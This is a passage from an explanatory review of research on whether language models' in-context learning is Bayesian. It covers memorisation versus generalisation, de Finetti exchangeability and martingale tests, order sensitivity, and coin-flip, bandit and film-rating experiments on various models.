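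Wurgaft and colleagues call their result a refutation, which is too strong. They trained their networks on far fewer tasks than the 16,384 to 32,768 at which Raventós and colleagues' main network reached its threshold. The architectures and noise levels differed, so the two thresholds need not be the same, but the experiment did not test the original networks at high diversity. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller network for 2 million steps above its threshold, and it did not move away from ridge regression. This is consistent with the formula, which predicts a crossover at a finite time whenever memorising has any advantage, but that time can be longer than any feasible training run. A decisive test would predict the crossover time for a network above the threshold, then train the network for at least that long.

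The same data are also hard to reconcile with the formula. If a network's predictions were exactly a weighted average of the two ideal predictions, they could not move closer to one without moving further from the other. A network that approaches both must have another source of error, which the formula leaves out and which shrinks with training.

### Weak points in the account

The complexity term is the least certain part of the account. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it from the size of compressed files. They wrote each predictor as a short Python program, added any table of tasks it needed, compressed it with four standard programs and used the smallest file size. This estimate captures the growth of the memorising predictor's table. But a transformer may struggle to learn a computation that takes one line of Python, or easily learn one that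 takes many.

In three classification conditions, the two predictors had similar losses and similar file sizes when there were few tasks, so the formula did not strongly favour either, but the networks clearly memorised. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five in those conditions, which made the fit good, though still imperfect. They acknowledge that this is a heuristic. Copying from a prompt may well be harder for a transformer than the size of the code suggests, but they derived the factor of five from the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

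The model is also limited to two candidate predictors. At the start of training, the formula puts nearly all the weight on generalising, but an untrained network does not generalise. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore exclude training before the point where some average of the two predictors fits the network reasonably well, a cut-off they chose by judgement. They also note that transformers trained on Markov chains go through four kinds of predictor, so the model would need to be extended for that case.

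They fitted the formula only to prompts from the training tasks. On new tasks, it differs from a fully Bayesian learner because its weight p depends on the training data but not on the prompt. In the two-urn example, the generalising predictor gives the prompt with 30 red balls in 50 draws about 64 times the probability that the memorising predictor does. A learner who was unsure which prior to use would treat this as strong evidence for generalising and shift its weight towards that predictor. The formula keeps the weight fixed, so we can't infer from its success on familiar tasks how networks combine the two predictors on unfamiliar ones.

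The formula implies that p should approach 1 if training continues and memorising has the lower loss. With a constant learning rate, which scales the weight updates, networks often stopped short of this. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought them closer to the predicted curve, but not reliably. In regression, it worked when the learning rate took 500 steps to reach its initial peak but failed when it took 5,000. Wurgaft and colleagues treat this shortfall as a departure from Bayesian behaviour that their assumptions don't explain.

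### Other ways to measure simplicity

Carroll and colleagues measure complexity in the trained transformer itself instead of in a separate program. Their measure, the local learning coefficient, roughly describes how much the weights can vary before the loss rises. A solution counts as simple if many nearby settings of the weights produce it. In Sumio Watanabe's Bayesian theory, which underlies this measure, the advantage of a lower loss grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of that amount. With enough data, the theory therefore favors a complex but accurate solution over a simpler, less accurate one, as Wurgaft and colleagues' formula does.

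This avoids the question of whether a short Python program is also simple for a transformer. But as Wurgaft and colleagues point out, the measure depends on the architecture and can't be applied directly to an ideal predictor. Carroll and colleagues therefore explain the order of events but don't predict a network's outputs or the step at which it will cross over. The two groups reached a similar trade-off using different measures, which is some support for it, although they studied closely related tasks.

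Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, connect simplicity to the training loss. They start from prequential coding, which compresses a dataset one item at a time, encoding each item with a model fitted to the items before it. The number of bits each item takes is its log loss, so the total code length is the loss that pretraining minimises.

Under Laplace's rule, the earlier sequence of five draws with three red balls has probability 1/60, so it takes 5.9 bits to encode. Someone who already knew the best-fitting share, 60% red, would need only 4.9 bits. The extra bit comes from having to learn the share from the draws. A model that takes more data to learn adds more bits, so a low total requires both a good fit and fast learning. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that pretraining therefore favours networks that infer simple models from their prompts.

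This simplicity is a property of the model inferred from the prompt, such as the urn's share of red balls, not of the pretrained predictor. On sequences from the training tasks, the memorising predictor has the shortest expected code because it has the lowest expected loss. The argument therefore can't explain why networks generalise first. Elmoznino and colleagues note that a complete code would also have to describe the learner, and that a learner can achieve a short code for a dataset by memorising it. They address this by training on many tasks. The length of the learner's description corresponds to Wurgaft and colleagues' complexity term, since a description of the memorising predictor would have to include its table of tasks. The training loss does not include this length, so the penalty for complexity has to come from something else about the network or its training.

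### Bayesian under which assumptions?

Raventós and colleagues call a network above the threshold non-Bayesian, while Wurgaft and colleagues count the same behaviour as approximately Bayesian. They mostly agree about what the network does, but they judge it against different priors. Ridge regression is the right answer if the prior is the Gaussian from which the tasks came, but not if the prior covers only the training tasks. This is why Wurgaft and colleagues think we should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian.

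They add a level to the analysis by asking which predictor a learner should adopt, given its training data, a preference for simplicity and a limited ability to learn from each sequence. Under those assumptions, generalising can be the best choice early in training, even though it has the higher loss, and memorising can be the best choice later. This resource-rational explanation is more informative than choosing whichever prior matches the final network, because one formula has to cover many task diversities and all of training after the excluded early part.

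However, this result depends heavily on its assumptions. In the invented case, the learner treats 40,000 training steps as if they were 200. A Bayesian with no computational limits would not discount evidence in this way, and Wurgaft and colleagues do not show that the discount, or the preference for simplicity, is the best use of limited computation. They show that the balance between generalising and memorising is close to what Bayes' rule gives, given how slowly networks learn and how strongly they favour simple solutions.

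## Whether predictions stay coherent under reordering and imagined data

Every comparison so far required choosing a prior, and the result could depend on that choice. Coherence tests don't require this choice because they compare a model's predictions with one another. Some sets of predictions are inconsistent with every prior. Reordering the examples in a prompt, or having the model continue the prompt with data it generates, can reveal such inconsistencies.

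### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Flips of a coin with an unknown bias are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a sequence depends only on the numbers of heads and tails, not on their order. The flips are not independent, because heads on the first makes heads on the second more likely.

Bayesian inference about a bias always has this property. If the items are independent given θ, the probability of the sequence is

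    P(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ P(y₁ | θ) · P(y₂ | θ) · … · P(yₙ | θ) p(θ) dθ

and reordering the items only reorders the factors. De Finetti's theorem is the converse. If an unlimited sequence is exchangeable, there is a latent parameter θ with exactly one prior p(θ) that gives the sequence's probabilities in this form. A predictor of an unlimited sequence therefore ignores order exactly when it makes the same predictions as Bayesian inference about a latent parameter. It need not contain anything that stores or updates θ.

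For coin flips, θ is the long-run share of heads. If we fix that share in a very long exchangeable sequence, every arrangement of the heads and tails is equally probable. The first few flips are then like draws without replacement from a large urn, which are almost independent and become exactly independent in the limit of an infinite sequence.

The theorem can fail for short sequences. Suppose someone draws both balls from an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Red-black and black-red each have a probability of 1/2, so the two draws are exchangeable. But two reds are impossible, so the average of θ² would have to be zero. θ would then always be zero, which contradicts the first ball being red half the time.

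*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) notes that de Finetti's theorem applies to a transformer only if the model's distribution over sequences is exchangeable. This is not guaranteed for an ordinary transformer, because it receives the position of each token. An exchangeable predictor can also be a poor one. For example, a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 is exchangeable, but it never learns from the flips it sees because its prior rules out every biased coin.

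### One imagined flip

Take the coin that landed heads seven times in ten. Under the uniform prior, the probability of heads on the next flip is 8/12. Now imagine that flip before making it. If it lands heads, the next prediction is 9/13, and if it lands tails, the next prediction is 8/13. Weighting these by the probabilities of the two outcomes gives

    (8/12) · (9/13) + (4/12) · (8/13) = 104/156 = 8/12

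Suppose a model imagines a coin flip by sampling from its own predicted probabilities. The imagined flip contains no new information about the coin, so the model's prediction, averaged over the possible outcomes, must equal its prediction without the flip. This requirement is called the martingale property, and it applies to any data the model imagines in this way.

The property follows from exchangeability. The weighted average is the probability that flip 12 lands heads, given only the ten real flips. In an exchangeable sequence, flips 11 and 12 are interchangeable, so it must equal the probability that flip 11 lands heads. A model that fails the test is therefore not exchangeable, and its predictions cannot come from exact Bayesian inference about a fixed θ with independent flips.

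The conclusion applies only to that kind of Bayesian. A Bayesian who is certain that heads and tails alternate is right to predict tails after heads and heads after tails. How far such alternatives help defend the Bayesian account is a separate question.

Passing the test doesn't establish exchangeability either. Suppose a predictor starts with a 0.5 probability of heads and, after each flip, moves that probability a tenth of the way towards the outcome. Its first move is to 0.55 or 0.45, which average 0.5. At every later step, the average of the two possible new probabilities, weighted by its own predictions, also equals its current probability, so it passes the test. But it gives heads a probability of 0.495 after HT and 0.505 after TH, because it gives more weight to recent flips, as the language models in Kossen and colleagues' experiments did to recent examples.

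A predictor can ignore the order of past data and still make incoherent predictions. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, restated here for a coin. A predictor gives tails a probability of 1/3 on each of the first two flips, and on the third a probability equal to the share of heads so far. Its third prediction is the same after HT and TH. But if the first flip lands heads, the predictor gives tails a probability of 1/3 on the second flip and, averaged over the second flip, 5/6 on the third.

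For coin flips, the martingale property makes HT and TH equally probable after any earlier flips. If later predictions also ignore the order of past flips, swapping any two neighbouring flips doesn't change the probability of the whole sequence. Together, the two conditions guarantee exchangeability, because repeated swaps can produce any order.

### Tests on models from GPT-3 to GPT-4

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the martingale test to language models. They used three kinds of data:

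- coin flips with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7
- numbers from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of −1, 0 or 1 and a variance of 1
- short patient records in words, each with a fever entry and a diagnosis, where the disease had a probability of 0.7 with fever and 0.3 without

Each prompt described the data as independent draws from one distribution, which implies that their order doesn't matter. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In the coin and Gaussian experiments, each model continued a prompt 200 times, and the researchers calculated three statistics.

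The first statistic compares the average of the first half of each continuation with the average of the second half. Under the martingale property, the expected difference is zero. The second statistic measures whether an imagined item is more closely related to the item right after it than to later ones. In an exchangeable sequence, the strength of the relationship doesn't depend on how far apart the items are.

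The third statistic measures uncertainty as the spread of parameter estimates across different continuations, as in Aswadi and colleagues' predictive Monte Carlo. For a Bayesian, this spread roughly halves when the amount of real data quadruples. Falck and colleagues measured the interquartile range of the estimates and checked how fast it shrank as the data grew.

They compared the first two statistics with 95% intervals from a Bayesian reference whose prior was nearly uninformative. With 50 flips in the prompt, using a quite different prior changed the intervals by only about 0.0001. They also discarded outlying continuations, which favours the models.

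Most models passed with coin-flip data when the continuation was half as long as the prompt. The main exceptions were the smaller GPT-3 and GPT-4. Failures were more common when the continuation was twice as long. With continuations ten times as long, which the researchers tried only on models they could run themselves, the share of ones kept drifting upward.

On Gaussian data with a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 failed clearly. GPT-3.5's outputs had a variance of 0.71, which is too low for a Bayesian, whose predictive variance is the noise variance (here 1) plus the remaining uncertainty about the mean. With a mean of 0, models often passed when the continuations were short. This task is harder than coin flips because numbers such as −1.3 take several tokens each. On the patient records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the Bayesian reference.

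Uncertainty shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closer to that rate. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when the prompt contained few coin flips. A strong prior near the true bias could explain this early overconfidence, but it would make the later uncertainty too narrow, whereas GPT-3.5's was too wide.

A failure on a long continuation is weaker evidence than a failure on a short one. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each flip, it has a 22% chance of at least one error in 25 flips and 63% in 100. Falck and colleagues mainly used short continuations for this reason. However, random errors would not obviously explain a steady drift towards ones.

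Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may make models less Bayesian. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only tuned models they tested, generally did worst, and other work had found that tuning makes models' probabilities less reliable. But their explanation is a conjecture based on two models. GPT-3.5 did best on the Gaussian martingale checks, and GPT-4 was available only through a chat interface, so they had to resubmit the whole sequence for every coin flip.

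All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the failures may not carry over to current ones. The closest repeat on newer models, *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), used multiple-choice questions instead of coins. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answered the same question many times in a row, with their earlier answers left in the prompt. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, which violates the martingale property, and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt reduced the drift, and so did fine-tuning the models to make early predictions match later ones.

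Letting the probabilities settle did not make Llama's answers more accurate. On a test of common-sense questions, its accuracy was 78% when it answered once and 50% when Kim and colleagues took its answer from a long run without the sampled answers. They also point out that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (2025) extends the martingale test to the beliefs that models express while reasoning, where the evidence is an argument instead of a coin flip.

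### What order sensitivity costs

In the preprint *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025, revised 2026), Chlon, Khamis and colleagues accept that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors for exchangeable data, but object to treating each violation as a refutation of the Bayesian account. Because training rewards low log loss, they ask how much the violations increase it.

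As the earlier derivation showed, if the Bayesian reference is the true source of the data, a model's expected excess log loss is the KL divergence between their distributions over whole sequences. Chlon and colleagues split it into one term per item. Let bₜ be the reference's distribution for item t, given the earlier items, and qₜ the model's. The excess loss on item t is log [bₜ(yₜ) / qₜ(yₜ)], and its expected value, given the earlier items, is the divergence from bₜ to qₜ. Adding the terms gives

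    expected excess log loss = E[ KL(b₁ ‖ q₁) + KL(b₂ ‖ q₂) + … + KL(bₙ ‖ qₙ) ]

The loss has no term that compares a model's predictions for two orders of the same examples. A model can therefore be sensitive to order and still have a low loss if its predictions stay close to the reference in the orders used to compute the loss.

To find the cost of order itself, fix a set of examples and let q_g be the model's prediction after order g. The reference b is the same for every order. Let q̄ be the average of the q_g. The divergence averaged over orders is

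    average KL(b ‖ q_g) = Σ b(y) [ log b(y) − average log q_g(y) ]

where the sum is over possible next items y. Adding and subtracting log q̄(y) splits it into two parts:

    average KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + Σ b(y) [ log q̄(y) − average log q_g(y) ]

The first part is the error that remains after averaging the predictions over orders, and the second is the extra error from using a single order. The second part is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, and it is zero when order makes no difference.

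Suppose the reference probability of heads is 2/3, while a model predicts 0.60 after half the orders and 0.72 after the other half. Predicting the average, 0.66, every time would add only 0.0001 bits of excess loss per prediction. The 12-percentage-point difference between orders adds another 0.0116 bits, which is almost all of the excess loss but still a small amount.

These results are identities that hold for any predictor, Bayesian or not, so only measurements can show whether a model is close to the Bayesian reference.

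### The measurements on Qwen2.5

Chlon and colleagues' main tests used Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, two open models from 2024. After 256 coin flips, the excess loss on the next flip was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 bits for the larger. With four possible symbols instead of two, the excess losses were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. Each figure is for one prediction at the end of a long prompt, not the total over the sequence.

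The results also concern adjusted predictions. Chlon and colleagues mixed each model's distribution with a uniform one given 1% of the weight, which limits the penalty for extreme errors. They disclose this and do not present the results as the models' own probabilities.

A close match after 256 flips does not favour Bayes' rule, because the raw frequency of heads gives nearly the same prediction by then. Chlon and colleagues therefore compared the models with frequency-based predictors on shorter prompts too. The table gives results for the smaller model on coin flips, in bits, after averaging its predictions over orders:

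| Flips in the prompt | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the Bayesian reference | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Extra divergence from the raw frequency | 0.134 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Extra divergence from Laplace's rule | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With four flips, the model's predictions were much closer to the Bayesian reference than to the raw frequency, which often gives one side a probability of zero. Laplace's rule matched the predictions almost as well as the reference did, and sometimes slightly better on the four-symbol task. This is expected because Laplace's rule is also Bayesian, with a uniform prior, and the reference differs only in its prior. The comparison rules out unsmoothed counting, but the model may still have learned to count and smooth.

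Chlon and colleagues calculated these divergences with the model's distribution first, so they are also not quite excess losses. The divergences also leave out the probability that the model gave to anything other than 0 or 1. With four flips in the prompt, that was about 9%, which adds about 0.14 bits of loss by the coauthors' formula. At that point, the model divided probability well between the two sides of the coin but still gave some probability to the text not being coin flips. By 256 flips, it gave almost none to anything other than 0 or 1.

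The match was less close in linear regression, where the models had to predict the next digit from pairs of numbers. Even after 100 examples, the excess loss was 0.13 bits for the smaller model and 0.16 for the larger. With two inputs instead of one, the excess loss was about 0.32 bits for both.

The extra loss from using a single order also varies between practical tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, averaging predictions over 16 orders of the examples lowered Qwen2.5-7B's loss by only 0.0023 nats relative to a single order. When the prompt contained pieces of evidence in an arbitrary order, averaging over orders lowered loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.0098 for Llama 3.1 8B. These tasks have no Bayesian reference, so the reductions measure the effect of order but not the total distance from an ideal predictor.

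### Position signals and the running tally

Chlon and colleagues traced much of the order sensitivity to positional encoding, which marks each token's position. In Qwen2.5-7B, they restarted the position numbers at every example, so the numbers still showed the order of tokens within an example but not the example's place in the list. On the Bayesian prediction task, the variation between orders fell about 21-fold. But the model's predictions did not improve, and its loss rose slightly from 0.616 to 0.636 nats. On a control task where the first example mattered, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats.

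Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers with different positional encodings on coin flips. The predictions of networks with an encoding varied slightly with the order of the flips, while those of a network without one varied only by rounding error. They conclude that exchangeability fails because of the encoding and not the architecture. However, they had designed these networks to ignore order when there was no encoding. In ordinary language models, each token can attend only to earlier ones, which Mittal and colleagues note does not guarantee order invariance.

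*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) proposes a transformer without positional encodings that attends to past examples as a set when predicting. Mittal and colleagues showed that such designs, including the one Müller and colleagues used for prior-data fitted networks, make predictions independent of the order of past examples but do not guarantee the martingale property. In their experiments, an ordinary transformer had about 10% lower loss than such a design on sequences longer than those in training.

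A final experiment tested whether Qwen2.5-7B uses a running tally of the flips. Chlon and colleagues could read the number of ones and the length of the sequence almost perfectly from the network's internal activity, but this alone does not show that the network uses them. They therefore used activation patching, copying a small part of the activity from one prompt to another with a different tally. In one late layer, this shifted the prediction 88% of the way towards the prediction for the first prompt, while copying random parts of the same size had almost no effect. The posterior for a coin depends on the flips only through the tally, but so do raw frequencies and Laplace's rule. The experiment therefore shows that the network tracks the right evidence, but does not show that it combines that evidence with a prior.

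### Small errors that accumulate

Chlon and colleagues scored predictions on data from outside the model, whereas Falck and colleagues let models continue from their own outputs. A small error that is harmless in the first case can grow in the second.

Suppose a predictor follows Laplace's rule but always adds one percentage point to the probability of heads. After 100 flips with 50 heads, it predicts 0.51 instead of 0.50, which adds only 0.0003 bits to its expected loss on the next flip. If it then generates its own flips, the extra heads enter the tally and raise later predictions. After 1,000 imagined flips, its average prediction has risen to about 0.534. With real flips, the tally would still reflect the coin's actual behavior, and the error would stay at one percentage point.

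Whether drift in a model's predictions matters depends on how they are used. Falck and colleagues describe a company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and has a language model fill in the rest to decide whether to stop early. If the model's predictions drift, its forecast for a patient depends on whether it fills in that patient first or last, and the estimated benefit of the drug can change even though no new patient has been treated. The model could have this problem and still have a low log loss on the next real patient. The drift does not affect someone who only wants that next prediction, for whom excess log loss is the more relevant measure.

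## How pretrained language models update on evidence

A martingale test can show that a language model's predictions are inconsistent with Bayesian updating from any prior, but not which step of the inference went wrong. Comparing the predictions with those of an explicit Bayesian model is more informative. The language model might start from a poor prior, change its predictions too much or too little with each piece of evidence, learn more from good news than from bad, or infer the right latent task and then fail to use it. Researchers have found signs of all four problems, although some have other explanations.

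### The starting prior

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave language models prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. They tested several small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with 50 wordings of the prompt, and every model favoured heads.

This prior is wrong about coins, but it may not be a mistake for the model. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and people may well write "heads" more often than "tails" after those words.

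Stating the coins' bias in the prompt did little to correct the models' predictions. When Gupta and colleagues added a statement that the coins land on heads a given percentage of the time, models without instruction tuning still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever the percentage. Instruction-tuned models did a little better, mainly when the stated percentage was 0% or 100%.

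Showing models example flips worked better than telling them the coin's bias. Three flips in the prompt brought Llama 3.1 8B's predictions much closer to the true bias, though the predictions still didn't match it after 100 flips. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the error comes from poor priors and that the models update roughly correctly.

That conclusion is plausible for short prompts but less so for long ones, because a prior's influence should shrink as evidence accumulates. Suppose a model's prior is equivalent to ten imaginary flips, seven of them heads, and the coin then lands heads 20 times in 100. The posterior predictive probability of heads is 27/110, or about 0.25, so the error has shrunk from 50 percentage points to about 5. If a large error remains after 100 flips, either the prior is equivalent to far more than ten flips or the model is updating incorrectly.

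### The size of each update

Gupta and colleagues' own results point to the updating. They gave models a sequence of 100 flips in which the probability of heads was 0.75 for the first 50 and 0.25 for the rest. Ordinary Bayesian updating for a fixed bias did not fit the models' predictions, so the researchers added a discount factor γ, which shrinks the old tallies before each new flip enters them:

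    after heads:   a ← γa + 1     b ← γb
    after tails:   a ← γa         b ← γb + 1
    probability of heads = a / (a + b)

With γ = 1 and both tallies starting at 1, the predictor follows Laplace's rule. With a smaller γ, the total a + b levels off at 1/(1 − γ), so the prediction is never based on more than that many flips' worth of evidence.

Discounting older flips fitted some models' behavior almost perfectly. The fitted values of γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, though Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight. Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.88, has an effective memory of about eight flips. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, at 0.31, gives 69% of the weight to the latest flip. Discounting also applies to the prior. At γ = 0.88, the prior loses more than 90% of its weight after 20 flips, so it can't explain errors that persist after 100.

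A short memory helped on this sequence because the coin's bias changed. By the end, a predictor that assumed a fixed bias would give heads a probability of about 0.5, twice the true value. But when a coin's bias is fixed, discounting older flips in the same way makes predictions fluctuate indefinitely when they should settle.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) compared models with a reference without a discount. They tested seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, in four settings: coin flips, film ratings, judgements of social conflicts and medical triage. In the coin setting, each model received 100 flips, one per message, and predicted the next one by answering A or B. They took the probability the model gave to the letter that stood for heads as its estimate and compared it with Laplace's rule.

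The predictions usually moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished the coins more clearly. But small models often stayed too close to 0.5, while large ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. BayesBench scores the coin predictions by absolute error, which penalizes both kinds of error equally when they are the same size, whereas log loss penalizes going too far more heavily. For example, after 75 heads in 100 flips, Laplace's rule gives 0.745. A prediction of 0.545 adds 0.12 bits to the expected log loss on the next flip, while a prediction of 0.945, equally far from 0.745, adds 0.31 bits.

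The large models' apparent overconfidence may come partly from how the question is asked. Someone who has to predict the next flip of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time should answer "heads" every time. A model tuned to give the best answer would therefore put nearly all its probability on heads, even if it had estimated the coin's bias correctly. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice questions do not directly measure a model's internal belief. Asking for the probability of heads as a number would help show whether the model overestimates the bias or estimates it correctly and picks the likelier outcome.

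The two coin studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Gupta and colleagues fitted a separate discount to each model and counted what remained as Bayesian updating, whereas BayesBench counts any discounting as error. But discounting doesn't explain the whole difference. Over many sequences from a coin with a bias of 0.75, a discounted predictor's estimates scatter around 0.75 without leaning towards 1, so something else must cause the overshoot. The format is a good candidate, because Gupta and colleagues had models continue a sentence instead of answering a quiz.

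Format affected the smallest Qwen model's accuracy. Its average error was 26 percentage points when flips arrived one per message, 15 when they arrived in groups of ten, and 18 when all 100 came in one message. The ideal prediction did not change, because the evidence was the same in every format and the prompt stated the running totals. Samanta and colleagues chose this model because it had the largest gap between formats, and the gap was smaller in larger models.

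The effect of model size is also unsettled. Gupta and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. They found no clear benefit from scale, and the largest model was often worse at using the coin flips.

Neither study covers the frontier models of 2026. Samanta and colleagues leave closed models to future work. Gupta and colleagues explain that their method needs the probability of each possible answer, which may not be available for closed models. Estimating these probabilities from repeated answers is expensive, and the model provider's software may distort the results.

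### Separating the prior from the updates

A curve of performance against the number of examples can in principle separate a poor prior from weak updating. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for this curve. In its simplest form, the examples come from one task, and a single alternative stands for all the others:

    p(next example) = [ρ₊ · P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ · P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊ · P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ · P₋^(Kn)]

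Here n is the number of examples in the prompt, ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the prior probabilities of the right task and the alternative, and P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that each task gives to a correct example. The efficiency K allows an example to count for more or less than one full Bayesian update. The formula is a posterior predictive in which each example multiplies the odds of the right task by (P₊/P₋) to the power K.

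Suppose the right task has a prior probability of 1%, P₊ is 0.8, P₋ is 0.2 and K is 1. Each example then multiplies the odds by four:

| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability of the right task | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Probability of the next correct example | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

A lower prior delays the rise without changing its shape, while halving K stretches the whole curve to twice its length. Neither changes the final level, P₊.

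Arora and colleagues tested the formula on small transformers trained on GINC, the synthetic dataset that Xie and colleagues built from five equally likely concepts. They compared it with a power law, a power law with an upper bound, and a logistic curve, none of which has a Bayesian derivation. When they fitted each curve to all the data, the errors were all between 2.7% and 2.8% of the average probability. When they fitted only the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula was the most accurate, with an error of 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for the power law and 8.1% and 11.4% for the other two.

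The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as they should be for five equally likely concepts, and the fitted K tended to be higher for longer examples, which carry more information. The roughly equal priors are better evidence for the formula than the closeness of the fit, because the researchers knew the true prior and did not use it in the fitting.

The formula had no such advantage on pretrained models. Arora and colleagues fitted the four curves to seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, using a mix of tests that included multiple-choice reasoning questions. Across all the tests, the average errors were between 16% and 17%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. They conclude that the models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning but do not claim to have proved that the models learn this way.

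The formula also weights all examples equally, so it can't represent the discounting of old evidence that Gupta and colleagues found. A model that discounts old evidence may stop improving because it never becomes certain of the task. Fitting the formula to that model's results could give a low P₊, which would wrongly suggest that the model had identified the task but did not know it well.

### Good news and bad news

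The coin experiments had no stakes, but *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) had Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, choose repeatedly between two slot machines that could pay out money. The model visited four imaginary casinos 24 times each. Each machine had a fixed 25% or 75% chance of paying 50 cents and otherwise paid nothing. The prompt listed the earlier results.

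The researchers fitted the model's choices with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard account of learning in psychology. If V is the estimated value of a machine and r is what it pays, then

    V ← V + α · (r − V)

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest result. Schubert and colleagues allowed separate rates for results that were better and worse than expected. Over 50 runs, the average rate was 0.87 for better-than-expected results and 0.10 for worse-than-expected ones.

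A learner with these rates would badly overvalue the machines. For a machine that pays half the time, the upward and downward changes balance when V is about 90% of the full payout. They balance at 74% for machines that pay a quarter of the time and at 96% for those that pay three quarters of the time. The better machine still has the higher value, so the learner can choose well even though it overvalues both.

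In another task, the prompt also reported what Claude would have been paid if it had chosen the other machine. Claude learned more from bad news than good news about that machine, reversing the earlier asymmetry. Both patterns favour the choice Claude had already made. When the prompt attributed some of the plays to someone else, a single learning rate was enough to describe how Claude learned from those results. Experiments with people have found similar patterns, though people's preference for good news in the first task was weaker than Claude's.

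Schubert and colleagues argue that the asymmetry is rational in these tasks. They trained small transformers to win as much as possible on similar slot machines, whose chances of winning were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Mikulik and colleagues found that such training tends to produce nearly Bayes-optimal agents. Schubert and colleagues' agents won more than Claude or the human participants, and their choices showed the same asymmetries.

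The argument supports the choices better than it supports the beliefs. Take a Bayesian with a uniform prior who has played a machine n times and expects it to pay with probability m. After another play, with r equal to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the new expectation is

    m + (r − m) / (n + 3)

The learning rate is 1/(n + 3) for both wins and losses, so it falls with experience. If the trained agents are close to Bayes-optimal, the asymmetry probably comes from how they choose rather than what they infer.

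For example, an agent that tends to repeat its own choices will often stay with a machine after a loss. Fitting a rule with no term for this tendency would produce a low learning rate for bad news. The same tendency could explain why the pattern reverses for the machine not chosen and disappears when someone else plays. Schubert and colleagues accept that another process could produce the fitted rates, but note that experiments with people have not yet supported such alternatives. They also leave open whether the asymmetry persists in tasks where it would reduce winnings.

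### Using what has been inferred

A model can also identify the latent task but make little use of it. To test this, Samanta and colleagues sorted the users of MovieLens, a film-rating site, into four types. They described each type to the models by its average rating for each of 50 films, replacing the titles and genres with neutral labels. The models then received one user's ratings of those films, one at a time, and had to identify the user's type and predict the user's rating of another film.

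The larger models were better at identifying the user's type. The average total variation distance from the Bayesian posterior over types fell from 61 points out of 100 for the smallest Llama model to 45 for the largest. But the distance for the predicted rating rose from 28 to 53, and it reached 66 for the largest Qwen model. Samanta and colleagues interpret this as a gap between inferring the user's type and using it.

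This comparison favors the reference, which has more information than the models. It uses the full range of ratings that each type gives each film, while the models received only averages. The descriptions also left out the film whose rating the models had to predict, so even a model that identified the type with certainty would have to estimate how that type rates the film. Samanta and colleagues describe the reference as an upper bound and expect some gap between it and the models.

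The distance measure may also explain why larger models seem worse. Suppose the reference probabilities for one to five stars are 5%, 10%, 25%, 35% and 25%. An uninformed model that gives each rating 20% is 25 points from the reference. A model that gives 100% to four stars, the most probable rating, is 65 points from it.

A better test compares each model with itself. The researchers told each model which type it had judged most likely and asked for the rating again. A coherent predictor should not improve on average when given this information, because its first prediction would already have used it. Some models did improve, but the gains were modest and uneven.

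The medical setting gave similar results. A simulated patient either described symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on a self-diagnosis. The best models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 0.8 by the middle of the conversation. Several medium and large models then judged the urgency of the case more accurately when the prompt stated the inferred style. These conversations have no exact posterior for comparison, but the improvement suggests that the models had inferred something useful without fully using it.

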